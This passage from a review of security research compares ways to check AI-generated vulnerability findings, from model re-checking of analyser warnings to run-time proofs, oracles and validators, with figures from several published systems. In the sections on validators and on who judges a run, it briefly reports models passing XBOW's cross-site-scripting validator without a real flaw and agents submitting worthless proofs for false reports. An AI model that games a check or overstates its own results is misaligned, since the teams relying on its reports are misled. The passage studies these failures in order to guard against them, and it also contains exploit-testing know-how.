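A model can also re-check the warnings of a conventional analyser. Du and colleagues tested this on 433 warnings from Tencent's advertising software, of which reviewers had found 328 false and 105 real. The warnings concerned null pointers, out-of-bounds access and division by zero, so many of the real ones were probably ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

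Simply asking a model whether a warning was real helped little. Claude Opus 4 kept 83% of the real bugs but dismissed only 26% of the false warnings, which raised precision from 24% to 26%. The other three models did about as badly. When asked to reason step by step, Opus 4 kept 94% of the real bugs but still dismissed only 25% of the false warnings.

A method called LLM4PFA did much better with help from static analysis, which extracts the conditions that must hold along the path from where a bad value arises to where it does harm. The model then looks up any other functions it needs and works out whether all the conditions can hold at once. With this method, the four models dismissed between 94% and 98% of the false warnings and kept between 75% (GPT-4o) and 88% (Opus 4) of the 105 real bugs. Du and colleagues say that companies expect a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, so they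 recommend that the method replace only one of Tencent's two rounds of human review.

Precision with LLM4PFA was between 83% and 93% in the test, but it would be lower in daily use. The researchers left out many false warnings because the surrounding code was incomplete or unavailable, and they estimate that more than 90% of all warnings are false. If 90% were false and Opus 4 performed as it did in the test, its precision would be about 62% instead of 83%. The test set may also have been easier than usual, since most of its warnings involved short stretches of code. In the cases that every method got wrong, functions averaged 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than in the set as a whole.

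Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, re-checked findings with agents that can search a repository and open files. Their main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs from a security non-profit, about half of which contain a planted flaw. Four conventional analysers together flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4 running in the SWE-agent framework, reduced this to 6.3%, compared with 23.0% for Sonnet 4 answering once without tools.

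The agent also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real flaws it judged, or 22%. It dismissed 0.4% of the cross-site scripting flaws, 1% of the database injections and 2% of the command injections, but 77% of the cases of weak encryption and 85% of the cases of weak hashing. In an injection flaw, the agent can follow the attacker's data to the dangerous line, but weak hashing has no such path, so the agent has to know which algorithms are too weak for which purpose. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent may treat such warnings as advice on good practice, or infer protections that do not exist.

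Although SWE-agent can run commands, it almost never executed the code it was checking. Xiong and Zhang studied 256 cases in which it correctly dismissed a warning that Sonnet 4 had accepted without tools. SWE-agent viewed files in all of them and ran Python in 39, often for a small calculation. In four cases it tried to compile or run a small Java test, but the environment had no Java compiler.

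Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with *ZeroFalse*, a system for filtering CodeQL's warnings. The model receives the annotated path of the suspicious data and a short set of rules for the type of flaw. On the OWASP Benchmark, Grok 4 dismissed about 85% of the false warnings. The published precision implies that it also dismissed about 9 of the 1,449 real flaws, compared with 314 for Sonnet 4 in the other study. The rules may explain part of the difference, since the real flaws Sonnet 4 dismissed were of types where a reader must know what counts as a flaw. However, the studies used different models and sets of warnings.

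Iranmanesh and colleagues calculate precision and recall with false alarms, rather than real flaws, as the positive class. Xiong and Zhang do the same for real projects. Their recall is therefore the share of false alarms that the filter removes, and their precision falls when the filter dismisses a real flaw. The table converts results from all three studies into the two rates used here.

| Filter and test set | Real kept | False kept | Factor *r*/*f* |
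|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues: Claude Opus 4, plain question, 433 warnings | 83% | 74% | 1.1 |
| Du and colleagues: Claude Opus 4 with LLM4PFA, same warnings | 88% | 6% | 15 |
| Xiong and Zhang: Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, OWASP Benchmark | 78% | 6% | 12 |
| Xiong and Zhang: Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, 50 C and C++ warnings | 96% | 5% | 21 |
| Xiong and Zhang: Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands, 50 Java warnings | 89% | 32% | 2.8 |
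| Xiong and Zhang: GPT-5 in OpenHands, same Java warnings | 33% | 7% | 5 |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues: GPT-5, 58 Java warnings | 100% | 9% | 12 |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro, same 58 warnings | 100% | 77% | 1.3 |

The best of these filters have factors between 12 and 21, closer to the 37.5 of the hypothetical run-time check than to the 1.6 or so of self-review. Running the code therefore has a large advantage over a model that only rereads its own finding, and probably a much smaller one over a model that can follow the code through the repository.

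A filter with a high factor can still be unsafe to use. In OpenHands, another agent framework, GPT-5 has a higher factor than Sonnet 4, but it dismissed 12 of the 18 real flaws it judged, while Sonnet 4 dismissed 2 of 19. Few security teams would accept missing that many real flaws, however short the remaining list of findings.

The results on real projects come from small sets with imperfect labels. One more false warning kept among the 50 C and C++ warnings would have cut that factor from 21 to about 11. The two people who labeled those warnings initially disagreed on 7, and a warning counted as real if it accurately described the code, even if it only concerned an unused variable. In the *ZeroFalse* set of 58 warnings, 29 of the 35 false ones came from two projects that had no real ones. Iranmanesh and colleagues labeled warnings by comparing them with the fix for a known flaw, so a correct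 warning about a different, undiscovered flaw would have counted as false. Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well on the OWASP Benchmark but dismissed only 8 of the 35 false warnings from real projects, so results on small test programs do not always carry over to real projects.

The C and C++ test also indicates why agents do better. The full agent dismissed 21 of the 22 false warnings, and Sonnet 4 without tools dismissed 8. Sonnet 4 still dismissed only 8 when Xiong and Zhang gave it, all at once, the same files the agent had opened. When they took away the agent's ability to move between files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%, mostly because it answered "unknown" for lack of evidence. The benefit seems to come from choosing what to read next based on the last file, not merely from having more code to read.

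### How models treat a tool's notes

Correct information from an analyser may not always help a model judge code. The results with LLM4PFA suggest that it can, but Liu and Gao found no clear benefit in an experiment of 16,572 audits, in which models judged functions with an analyser's notes beside them. For each risky operation, the notes list the checks that protect it and the guarantees that are missing. When every note was true, accuracy rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be chance. Notes limited to the operations that the repair touched raised it by 0.06 for DeepSeek-chat, which was not statistically significant either.

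Of the false notes, only the assurances significantly reduced detection, by up to 19 percentage points. Liu and Gao also found that DeepSeek-chat's answers disputed at least 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. The answers often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on.

These errors seem to have come mostly from DeepSeek-chat not checking the notes against the code. When Liu and Gao asked it to do so in a separate call, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings. They then ran this check before the audit and gave the audit the confirmed notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On functions not used to design the method, detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. A second model, Qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

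Changing the instructions was less reliable. Presenting the assurances as claims to be verified raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions that Liu and Gao used to choose the wording. On new functions, the gain shrank to 7 points and was no longer significant. Printing the source line that contradicted a false note did not help, because the models did not use the contradiction unless asked to check.

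These results suggest that a reviewer should be most careful with a tool's claims that something is safe. If an analyser wrongly reports that a value is bounded or that a path cannot occur, a model given that report will often not notice the error. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, and each could be refuted from the function alone. A real analyser's mistaken guarantee might depend on other functions and be harder to catch.

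The separate check also wrongly rejected 45% of the true warnings, but only 2% of the true assurances. A finding is also a warning that something is missing, so a model that checks findings one at a time may reject many real ones. This is tentative because the figures come from one model and from short notes about single operations, not full findings.

### Why a second reading errs in both directions

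A model that rereads the code can dismiss a false warning if it finds something in the repository that contradicts it. One OWASP test program stores the user's input in an in-memory table under one key, then builds a system command from a harmless constant stored under another. CodeQL and Semgrep both warn of command injection because they track data into and out of the table without distinguishing the keys, but a model can tell the keys apart. Another program names a weak encryption mode as a fallback, but a configuration file selects a strong one. SWE-agent opened that file and correctly dismissed the warning. In about half of the 256 cases it corrected, the agent had opened at least one file besides the flagged one.

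Similarly, models dismiss real flaws when they see something that only seems to contradict the finding, such as a check that covers most inputs but not all, a tool result that wrongly suggests the code is safe, or a judgement that the problem is merely bad practice.

Models also confirm false findings because they notice a different problem nearby. In the OWASP Benchmark, the programs with safe encryption that agents wrongly flagged also print internal error details to the user. The agents treated that leak as confirmation of the encryption warning, although it is a separate weakness. DeepSeek Chat was especially prone to this. In 145 cases it correctly cleared a safe program when it answered in a single response, but called the same program vulnerable when it worked as an agent. Xiong and Zhang found that it had moved from checking the warning to looking for anything wrong, such as missing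 cookie settings or unhandled exceptions.

A stricter model generally dismisses more false warnings but also more real ones. On the 50 Java warnings, GPT-5 in OpenHands dismissed 28 of the 30 false ones it judged, along with 12 real ones. DeepSeek Chat in the same framework dismissed no real ones, but only 12 of 31 false ones. For weak encryption, the main problem was poor separation of real and false warnings rather than strictness. Sonnet 4 dismissed most of the real cases, yet this was also one of the types in which false warnings most often survived the filter.

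Liu and Gao's finding that models seldom misread the code itself rests partly on a preliminary test. They asked DeepSeek-chat to predict the output of 135 short Python programs and checked 1,257 factual claims in its reasoning. None of the 337 claims about program structure was wrong. All the errors concerned values that arise only during a run, such as the length of a string or the number of times a loop repeats. Liu and Gao detected these errors by comparing the model's claims with a recorded execution of each program. About 3% of the claims about such values were wrong in one set of programs and 0.4% in the other. The programs were short and the model nearly always predicted the output correctly, so such errors are probably more common in production code.

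## How a run-time check tests a claimed flaw

Running the program directly shows the kind of value that the model in Liu and Gao's preliminary test sometimes got wrong. The reviewer still has to decide what to run and what result would count as the flaw. With some differences in detail, most published systems state the claim, build an isolated copy of the program, run it from an entry point an outsider could reach, observe what happens, apply an oracle and record a verdict.

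### From the claim to the run

"The parser handles lengths badly" is too vague to test. "A file whose declared length exceeds its contents makes the parser read past the end of a buffer" names a cause, a kind of input and an effect, so a run can show it to be false. To get claims this specific, *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a model read the report and the code, then write down the root cause, the consequence and the oracle that would show it.

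That model also rejects reports with factual errors before anyone spends time testing them. One report on Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, claimed that copying zero bytes from a null pointer breaks the rules of the Rust language. The model compared two versions of Rust's documentation, found that the rule had changed, and correctly rejected the report.

The tester then builds the program in a container or virtual machine, a sealed-off environment with its own files. This protects the tester's computer and leaves fewer other possible causes for the result. In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) have a model write a test for each finding and run it in a container with a read-only file system, 512 MB of memory, one processor and a 120-second time limit.

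Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Antiproof*, put more effort into making the copy resemble a real installation. Their system checks that the version, dependencies, feature settings and deployment options match the finding, since a flaw may exist only in some configurations. Leftovers from earlier runs can also spoil a result, so Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026), in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, delete traces of any earlier successful command injection before each new attempt.

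The test should enter the program where an attacker could, such as through a network request, an uploaded file or a library's public function. A test that starts deeper in the program may skip the checks that protect the code. Shakevsky and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of proof. A proof of vulnerability triggers the flaw in isolation, perhaps from a small program that calls one function. A proof of exploitability attacks the deployed system from end to end and gains something an attacker did not already have, such as the contents of a private file.

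It is not always clear which entry points attackers can reach. The systems that Shakevsky and colleagues scanned had no precise threat model (a statement of who the attacker is and what they can reach), so the researchers had language models infer one from the documentation. A mistake in the inferred threat model would affect every verdict that relies on it.

During the run, the tester records the program's output and any side effects, and the oracle turns these into a yes or no. In Shakevsky and colleagues' notation, *O*(*E*, π) is 1 if the proof π demonstrates a given attacker capability in the environment *E*, and 0 otherwise. Reporting a flaw means claiming that some π gives a result of 1. One success establishes this if the oracle is correct and the environment is realistic. A result of 0 rules out only that π.

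### What each verdict allows a reviewer to say

Korda and Evron's system ends each run with one of five verdicts: confirmed, not reproduced, blocked, inconclusive or error. It has no "partial" verdict, which a reviewer needs when a run supports only some of the claim. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* has a similar category, "conditionally exploitable", for a weakness that depends on stated preconditions, but its system assigns that label by reading the code. Proving that a vulnerability exists without proving that it is exploitable is also a partial result.

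| Verdict | What happened | What a reviewer can say |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The oracle detected the claimed behaviour | It occurs in this version and configuration, with this input |
| Partial | The run showed part of the claim, or showed it only under added conditions | The part shown is real, and the rest is still a claim |
| Not reproduced | The test ran properly and the oracle detected nothing | This test did not trigger the behaviour |
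| Inconclusive | The test ran, but its result fits either answer | Nothing new about the flaw |
| Error | The build failed or the test itself broke | Nothing about the flaw, and the test needs repair |

"Blocked" presumably means that a protection stopped the attempt. This is more informative than "not reproduced" because it identifies a defence that the reviewer can examine.

A list that only separates confirmed findings from the rest hides these differences. Of the 46 findings that Korda and Evron's system did not confirm, 33 ended as inconclusive, blocked or in error, and only 13 counted as "not reproduced". The system tries to repair errors by returning the error message to the model, which rewrites the test up to three times. Their examples of errors include a crash at run time, but if the finding is about memory corruption or denial of service, a crash of the target, unlike a crash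 of the test program, may be evidence of the flaw.

### Oracles for different types of flaw

Most automated testing relies on general signals such as crashes. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, examined twelve systems that adjust their tests to feedback and found only two with oracles designed for security. The others could detect a security flaw only if it affected something they already measured. A login bypass usually doesn't, because the program keeps running normally while it gives an unauthorized user access.

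Memory errors have the best general oracle, the sanitizer. Its report shows that the program made an illegal memory access, such as writing outside a buffer or using freed memory, and gives the location. It does not show whether the program or the test was at fault.

For injection and file access, the oracle checks for an effect that should be impossible without the flaw. Shakevsky and colleagues use random secrets for this. If the attacker's proof returns a secret stored in a protected file, it must have read the file. If the secret appears where only code running on the target could have put it, the attacker has run code there. The secret is practically impossible to guess, so an accepted proof is strong evidence that the security boundary failed.

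These oracles check what the attacker gained, not which mistake made it possible, so a single one can cover many types of flaw. According to Shakevsky and colleagues, the code-execution oracle can validate nine of the top ten weakness types on a 2025 list of actively exploited flaws. The exception is cross-site scripting, which takes effect in the victim's browser.

Ni and colleagues' results suggest how much specificity varies between effects. Their automatic oracles accepted 490 attacks on JavaScript packages with known flaws. The researchers reviewed these attacks by hand and upheld 96% of those involving access to files outside the intended folder, 95% for system command injection, 88% for code injection and 76% for prototype pollution. In prototype pollution, an attacker alters an object from which most other objects in a JavaScript program inherit properties. Some tests passed that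 shared object directly to the package, which an attacker usually cannot do. All the packages were known to be vulnerable, so these shares would probably be lower in code where flaws are rare.

Access control is harder to check because a forbidden action looks the same as a permitted one. A response containing an invoice is correct if the owner requested it and a breach if anyone else did. An oracle needs information about which requests the server should have refused. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026) defines seven oracles for such flaws in web interfaces, some of which need logins for at least two users. It also notes that OpenAPI schemas, the usual machine-readable descriptions of these interfaces, cannot express who may do what. The tester has to get the policy from another source or infer it.

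Even when the access policy is known, the server's response can be misleading. Some tools compare the responses that two users receive and flag a breach if they are similar enough. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) calls this brittle because it depends on a fixed similarity threshold. Comparing responses also fails for unauthorized changes, which typically leave no trace in the response. That benchmark instead checks the victim's record in the database for the change. This is much more specific, but an outside tester will not have access to the database.

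Timing evidence is the least specific of these. Cryptographic code should take the same time for every secret key, because an attacker could learn about the key from small differences in time. A tool such as Dudect runs the code many times on different classes of input and uses a statistical test to check whether the average times differ. *DALC-CT* (2026) calls the guarantees weak because the operating system and other programs add noise to the measurements. *SILENT* (2025) adds that repeated measurements may not be independent, which can make the statistical test unreliable. It also cites a study whose participants named false positives as a main objection to such tests.

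Response time can also be evidence of database injection, because an attacker's input can make a database pause. The tester can choose the length of the pause, which makes the signal much easier to separate from noise. XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* describes a case in Z-Push, an open-source server for synchronising email, where a model suspected database injection after noticing odd behaviour at login. XBOW's system compared controlled requests with harmless ones and reported the flaw only once the difference in timing proved consistent.

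### Strict and lenient validators

Two oracles for the same flaw can require different amounts of evidence. Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, discusses this choice in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, in terms of validators, programs that check the evidence an AI agent submits. XBOW sells an automated system that looks for vulnerabilities and checks them with run-time checks, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

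Suppose an agent claims it can read any file on a server. A lenient validator accepts one request that returns a standard system file. A strict validator requires a small program that returns the contents of whichever file the validator names. Dolan-Gavitt says the lenient validator lets through more false positives and the strict one misses more real flaws.

Many machines have a similar copy of the standard password file, so its contents do not prove which machine it came from. Dolan-Gavitt describes an agent that made a quoting mistake and read its own machine's password file instead of the target's. The strict validator would catch this mistake, but it would presumably also reject a real flaw that exposes only one folder.

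The hypothetical reader described earlier produced 58 findings, 8 of them real. A lenient validator that accepts all 8 real findings and 5 of the 50 false ones has a precision of 62%. A strict validator that accepts 5 real findings and no false ones has a precision of 100%, but it rejects the other 3 real flaws. The strict validator is the better choice if someone will review the rejected findings later. If the team discards them, it loses 3 real flaws to avoid reading 5 false reports.

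A validator can also be stricter when the tester has more control over the target. Someone who installs the software can plant a canary, a hard-to-guess string in a place that no attacker should reach, and accept only evidence that contains it. Someone testing another organisation's live website cannot plant anything, and may have to rely on rules of thumb that Dolan-Gavitt says produce somewhat more false positives. Cross-site scripting is an exception, because the validator can open the page in its own browser and check whether the script runs.

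Dolan-Gavitt acknowledges that canaries do not eliminate one kind of false positive. Many applications for home file servers deliberately let their users read every file on the machine. An agent that retrieves the canary from such a server has proved that it can read the file, but it has not found a flaw, because the program is working as intended.

### Who judges the run

The model that made the claim tends to find success when it also judges the run, though it has the advantage of already knowing the code and the test. Zhao and colleagues gave false bug reports to two ordinary coding agents, which failed to reject 96% and 85% of them and submitted worthless proofs of concept.

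Zhao and colleagues' own system gives a second model instance the report, the test and the recorded evidence, but not the first instance's reasoning. The second instance writes down what signal a real flaw would produce, then repeats the test in a fresh workspace, with instructions to rely on its own results over earlier claims. In one case, the claimed flaw was a possible overflow from shortening a 64-bit number to 32 bits. The second instance listed a particular sanitizer error as the expected signal, ran the test under several settings, never got the error and rejected the proof.

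A second model can judge evidence that nobody anticipated. For example, one bug in Firefox's JavaScript engine made it take an unnecessarily slow path when converting certain strings to numbers, without causing a crash or a wrong answer. The evidence was that the affected operation took 165 milliseconds, while a nearly identical one took 5. The second model can also consider whether the test resembles anything a real user or attacker would do. But it may make the same mistakes as the first model, especially in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, which used the same model in both roles.

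A fixed program gives the same answer each time, and people can inspect it once instead of inspecting every finding. Shakevsky and colleagues treat the model that writes the proofs as an untrusted attacker and review the oracles and environments by hand. But a mistake in an oracle could produce a wrong verdict for every finding it checks. Dolan-Gavitt describes three cases in which a model satisfied XBOW's validator for cross-site scripting without finding such a flaw.

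A good reason to validate findings outside the model is that whoever wrote a test should not also decide whether it passed, which applies to people too. XBOW argues that validation has to happen outside the model because language models do not observe reality, but this seems overstated for an agent that runs commands and reads their output. Dolan-Gavitt was more cautious in 2025, saying that models could not yet be trusted to validate their own findings and that this might change.

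Fixed programs are least useful for checking flaws that break a rule specific to one application, such as a discount that customers should be able to use only once, because somebody has to tell the program the rule. Ni and colleagues used fixed oracles to decide whether the effect occurred, then had people judge whether each accepted test was realistic.

### A 64-byte buffer, checked four ways

The earlier function that copies *n* bytes into a 64-byte buffer without checking *n* shows how much a test's verdict depends on where the test enters the program. Suppose the function's only caller receives messages from the network and caps *n* at 48, and a model reports a buffer overflow.

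| Evidence | What it shows | Verdict on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the function alone | Nothing in the function limits *n* | Undecided |
| Reading the whole program | The only caller passes at most 48 | False, if the cap works as it appears to |
| Sending a 100-byte message through the public entry point | The function copies 48 bytes and the sanitizer reports nothing | Not reproduced |
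| Calling the function directly with 100 bytes | The function writes 36 bytes past the buffer | Weakness confirmed, but no vulnerability shown |

A reader who sees only the function can say that it would overflow if a caller passed more than 64. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) calls such findings "potential" and reports the condition along with the flaw. Risse and colleagues found that such conditions are very common.

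Reading the whole program gives the only evidence here that covers every input, since 48 is less than 64. But it depends on details that are easy to misread. If the caller treats *n* as a signed number and rejects only values above 48, a negative length would pass the check, and the copy might then convert it to a very large positive one. The reader also has to be right that no other caller exists.

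The run through the public entry point tests how the cap actually behaves, but only for the messages that the tester sent. The run is more useful if the tester also records that the function ran and received 48, because the result would look the same if the caller had discarded the message for some other reason. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) run a check of this kind in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, using a debugger to see whether an input reaches the intended function.

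When a test calls the function directly, the sanitizer accurately reports an overflow, but the overflow happens only because the test passed a value that the program never passes. Sheng and colleagues count a crash only if a test that uses the library's public functions correctly could cause a crash at the same place. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), an automated system triggered 43 false crashes, some because its tests called internal functions with wrong buffer sizes.

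The verdict on the direct call would change if the copying function were part of a library's public interface. Any program could then call it with 100 bytes, and the cap in one caller would protect only that caller. The reviewer would have to check whether the documentation limits *n* to 64.

A test that calls a function directly can also miss a real flaw. *Graph Is the Verifier* describes a function in PJSIP, a library for internet calls, that reads one character from a buffer. The function looks harmless, but a caller parsing a malformed message can move the reading position past the end of the buffer. A test that called the function directly with an ordinary buffer would not trigger the flaw.

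## What running the code did to true and false reports in published tests

Several research groups have built systems that read code, collect findings and then run a test on each finding that still looks plausible. Most of these groups publish how many findings remained after each step, but the counts don't show how many of the discarded findings were real flaws. Only a review of those findings can show that, and few groups have done one.

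### OpenAnt, from 64,132 functions to 144 reproduced flaws

Korda and Evron ran their system, OpenAnt, on eight open-source projects, including the cryptographic library OpenSSL, the publishing platform WordPress, and the workflow automation tools Flowise and n8n. A conventional program analysis first picks out the functions that outside input can reach. A model, Claude Sonnet 4, explores the code around each function and decides whether an attacker could exploit it. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4, looks for flaws in the exposed functions, then rereads them as a remote attacker with a browser but no administrator's account. In this second reading, it must try several lines of attack, and a flaw counts only if it harms somebody other than the attacker. Finally, Sonnet 4 writes a test for each surviving finding, and the system runs it in a container.

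| Step | Remaining | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| All functions | 64,132 | |
| Outside input can reach them | 2,281 | 96% |
| Judged exposed to attack | 586 | 74% |
| Flagged as possibly vulnerable | 376 | 36% |
| Left after adversarial reading | 190 | 49% |
| Reproduced by running a test | 144 | 24% |

The adversarial reading, a form of the re-checking described earlier, removed 186 findings, and running the tests left 46 more unconfirmed. Korda and Evron list the common reasons for rejection: the program cleaned the input, a login blocked the attack, the flaw affected only the attacker's own data, or the browser or hosting platform prevented it. These are good reasons if the model applied them correctly, but Korda and Evron report no check that the 186 findings were false, and their system did not run tests on them.

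Very different facts could produce the same funnel. The table gives two invented cases that both match OpenAnt's last three counts.

| Step | Case A, real | Case A, false | Case B, real | Case B, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (376) | 160 | 216 | 260 | 116 |
| Left after reading (190) | 155 | 35 | 180 | 10 |
| Reproduced (144) | 142 | 2 | 139 | 5 |

In case A, running the tests raises precision from 82% to 99% and loses 13 real flaws. In case B, it raises precision only from 95% to 97% and loses 41 real flaws, in addition to the 80 lost in the reading step. A team should be pleased with its run-time checks in case A but worried about both steps in case B. Korda and Evron's view is closer to case B. They regard the 46 unconfirmed findings as plausible flaws that their automatic tests could not reproduce, usually because the software needed a complicated environment.

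The 144 confirmations also need some caution. The scans ran without human intervention, and the model writes the test that prints the verdict, so no separate oracle decides whether the flaw occurred. Korda and Evron call 144 out of 190 a lower bound on the accuracy of the reading step, but that holds only if nearly all the tests were sound.

Results varied widely between projects. Flowise and n8n accounted for 113 of the 144 reproduced findings. The adversarial reading rejected 34% of the flagged functions in Flowise, 70% in WordPress and 89% in OpenSSL. In OpenSSL, 3 of 28 flagged functions remained, and a test reproduced one. The OpenSSL flags may have been mostly false, since experts have searched that code for decades, or the flaws left in such code may be subtle and the model may have dismissed some of them. Reproduction rates also varied by type of flaw. Tests reproduced 16 of 18 findings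 about access to files outside the intended folder, 10 of 17 about cross-site scripting and similar injected content, and 2 of 6 about exhausting a server's resources.

Shakevsky and colleagues reported a similar gap at a larger scale. Their detectors raised 17,574 candidates in 50 open-source projects, and their system then produced 1,212 isolated proofs of vulnerability and 510 end-to-end proofs of exploitability. The researchers selected 100 findings for manual review because they lacked time for more. The system produced 100 isolated and 63 end-to-end proofs in the database MariaDB, but 180 isolated and only 3 end-to-end proofs in the operating system FreeBSD. The low end-to-end count for FreeBSD could mean that attackers cannot reach most of its flaws, or that attacking a whole operating system is much harder for a model.

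### Flaws in code that two scanners had passed

Run-time checks can also support true reports about code in which other tools found no problems. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, ran two conventional scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, on 1,355 standalone Python files from three security datasets. Neither scanner reported anything in 654 of the files.

A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, read each of those 654 files five times. The researchers kept any suspicion that appeared in at least three readings, which gave 394 candidate flaws in 235 files. The same model then tested each candidate in five separate attempts, writing tests and running them in a container without network access. A candidate counted as confirmed if at least three attempts confirmed it.

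| Verdict | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 120 | 30% |
| Partial | 20 | 5% |
| Not triggered | 208 | 53% |
| Inconclusive | 46 | 12% |

The 120 confirmed candidates were in 83 files, about 13% of the files that the scanners had passed. Some of these flaws belong to types that neither scanner reported in any of the 1,355 files. For example, the model confirmed 15 cases of code using a random number generator too predictable for security (CWE-338).

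Most of this evidence comes from RedCode, a dataset that tests whether coding agents will run or write risky code. It supplied 315 of the 394 candidates and 106 (88%) of the 120 confirmations. In SecurityEval, the only hand-curated dataset of the three, the model confirmed 2 of 37 candidates. Pourleyli and colleagues warn that the overall confirmation rate mostly reflects code written to be adversarial or vulnerable, so it does not predict how often ordinary code that passes a scanner is exploitable.

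The same small model also both proposed and confirmed the flaws. It confirmed all 29 candidates in two categories of weak randomness. Pourleyli and colleagues point out that a test for this weakness often just demonstrates that the generator is not cryptographic. That is already evident from the source code, so running the test adds little information. Running the code was more informative when the test had to achieve something, such as accessing a file outside the intended folder. The model confirmed 7 of 35 candidates for that flaw, and none of its candidates for code injection or unrestricted file upload.

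No security analyst checked the verdicts, so the study does not show how many of the 394 candidates were real flaws. If all 120 confirmations are correct, the model's precision when it only read the code was at least 30%. It could be much higher, because a candidate that the tests did not trigger may still be a real flaw. The study also cannot show what share of the 654 files were vulnerable, because the model tested only the files it had already flagged.

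### Fuzzing, coding agents and guided validation on known flaws

A set of known flaws makes it possible to measure what a method misses. For *Veritas*, Zheng, Jana and colleagues (2026) collected 20 real out-of-bounds flaws, in which a program reads or writes outside a buffer, from ten open-source projects. They marked by hand where the attacker's data enters each program and where it does harm. This took more than 40 person-days, which helps explain why the set is so small.

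The Veritas system analyses stripped binaries, which are compiled programs without the names and labels that make source code readable. A conventional analysis first traces data from an input to a risky memory access. GPT-5.4 then follows each trace one function at a time and decides whether the access could go out of bounds. Finally, model-driven agents try to trigger the error while monitoring the program with a debugger and Valgrind, which detects memory errors.

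The table shows how many of the 20 flaws each method found. It also shows the false positives on seven program versions for which Veritas validated every candidate. These versions contain nine of the flaws.

| Method | Input | Known flaws found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++, a fuzzer | Source, built with sanitizers | 2 (10%) | 0 |
| RepoAudit, a specialised model-based auditor | Source | 6 (30%) | 21 |
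| Codex with GPT-5.4 | Source | 5 (25%) | 24 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Source | 7 (35%) | 186 |
| Claude Code with code-review instructions | Source | 5 (25%) | 77 |
| Claude Code with binary-analysis tools | Binary | 5 (25%) | 10 |
| Veritas | Binary | 18 (90%) | 0 |

Three conventional analysers found none of the 20 flaws and produced between about 80 and 299 false positives each.

The fuzzer ran on three processor cores for eight hours per flaw. As is typical of pure run-time evidence, everything it reported was real, but it seldom reached the right part of the program in the right state. Claude Code found more flaws but also produced 186 false positives, by far the most of any model-based method. Of these, 131 came from one image library, giflib.

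These results do not compare reading with running, because Codex and Claude Code had permission to build and test the programs, with two hours for each audit. Their low recall therefore does not show how well a model that can only read would do. The scoring may also have counted some of their correct reports as false, because any finding that matched none of the known flaws was marked false. Veritas also had the advantage of being designed for this one type of flaw, and the researchers compiled the programs without optimisation, which makes binaries easier to analyse.

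In one case, Claude Code read the right source code in matio, a library for reading MATLAB data files, but dismissed a real flaw. A function reserves memory for *n* eight-byte pointers and then fills them in a loop that runs *n* times. Claude Code rejected the finding because both the memory size and the loop count depend on *n*. But the size is *n* multiplied by eight. If *n* is large enough, that product no longer fits in 64 bits and wraps around to a small number, while the loop still runs *n* times. Veritas tracked the multiplication, and Valgrind then reported a write just past the end of a block of size zero.

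The best evidence for the run-time step comes from Veritas. On the seven program versions, the conventional analysis produced 2,002 traces, which GPT-5.4 turned into 623 candidates. These included all nine known flaws, along with many repeats and false alarms that a reviewer would have had to sort out without the run-time step. After validation, Zheng and colleagues counted no false positives, and Veritas still found all nine flaws.

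On the other seven versions, the researchers validated a tenth of the candidates (334 of 3,344) and found two false positives. At that rate, the rest would contain about 18 more, but this is a rough guess because both errors came from the same program and had the same cause. The tool that recovers code from the binary gave the wrong size for an object, so the model predicted an overflow too early. Running the program confirmed that it could write the predicted number of bytes. The system accepted the finding even though those bytes stayed inside the real object and Valgrind reported nothing.

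### When experts reviewed the rejected findings

*SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the review that most funnels lack. It studies smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that often control money. The system starts from a written finding and collects the functions that matter to it, and a language model, DeepSeek-R1, writes a test. If the test fails to compile or run, the model receives the error messages and tries again. The system then compares a relevant value before and after the attack. For a finding that anyone can take over somebody else's token, the value is the token's recorded owner.

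The system confirmed 119 of 139 known flaws in one benchmark and 370 of 428 in another, which the researchers drew from commercial audit reports. Two security experts judged 117 and 365 of these confirmations correct, so precision was about 98% and 99%, and recall was 84% and 85%.

The comparison of values mattered most on repaired contracts. Chen and colleagues had experts fix all 139 contracts in the first benchmark and 100 in the second, then gave the system the original findings, which were now false. The model still wrote tests that ran successfully for 64 of the 139 and 57 of the 100, but the comparison rejected all but one in each group. On the unrepaired contracts, the comparison reduced correct confirmations only from 120 to 117 in the first benchmark and from 369 to 365 in the second. A test that runs without errors is therefore weak evidence of a flaw, and most of the evidence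 came from the comparison.

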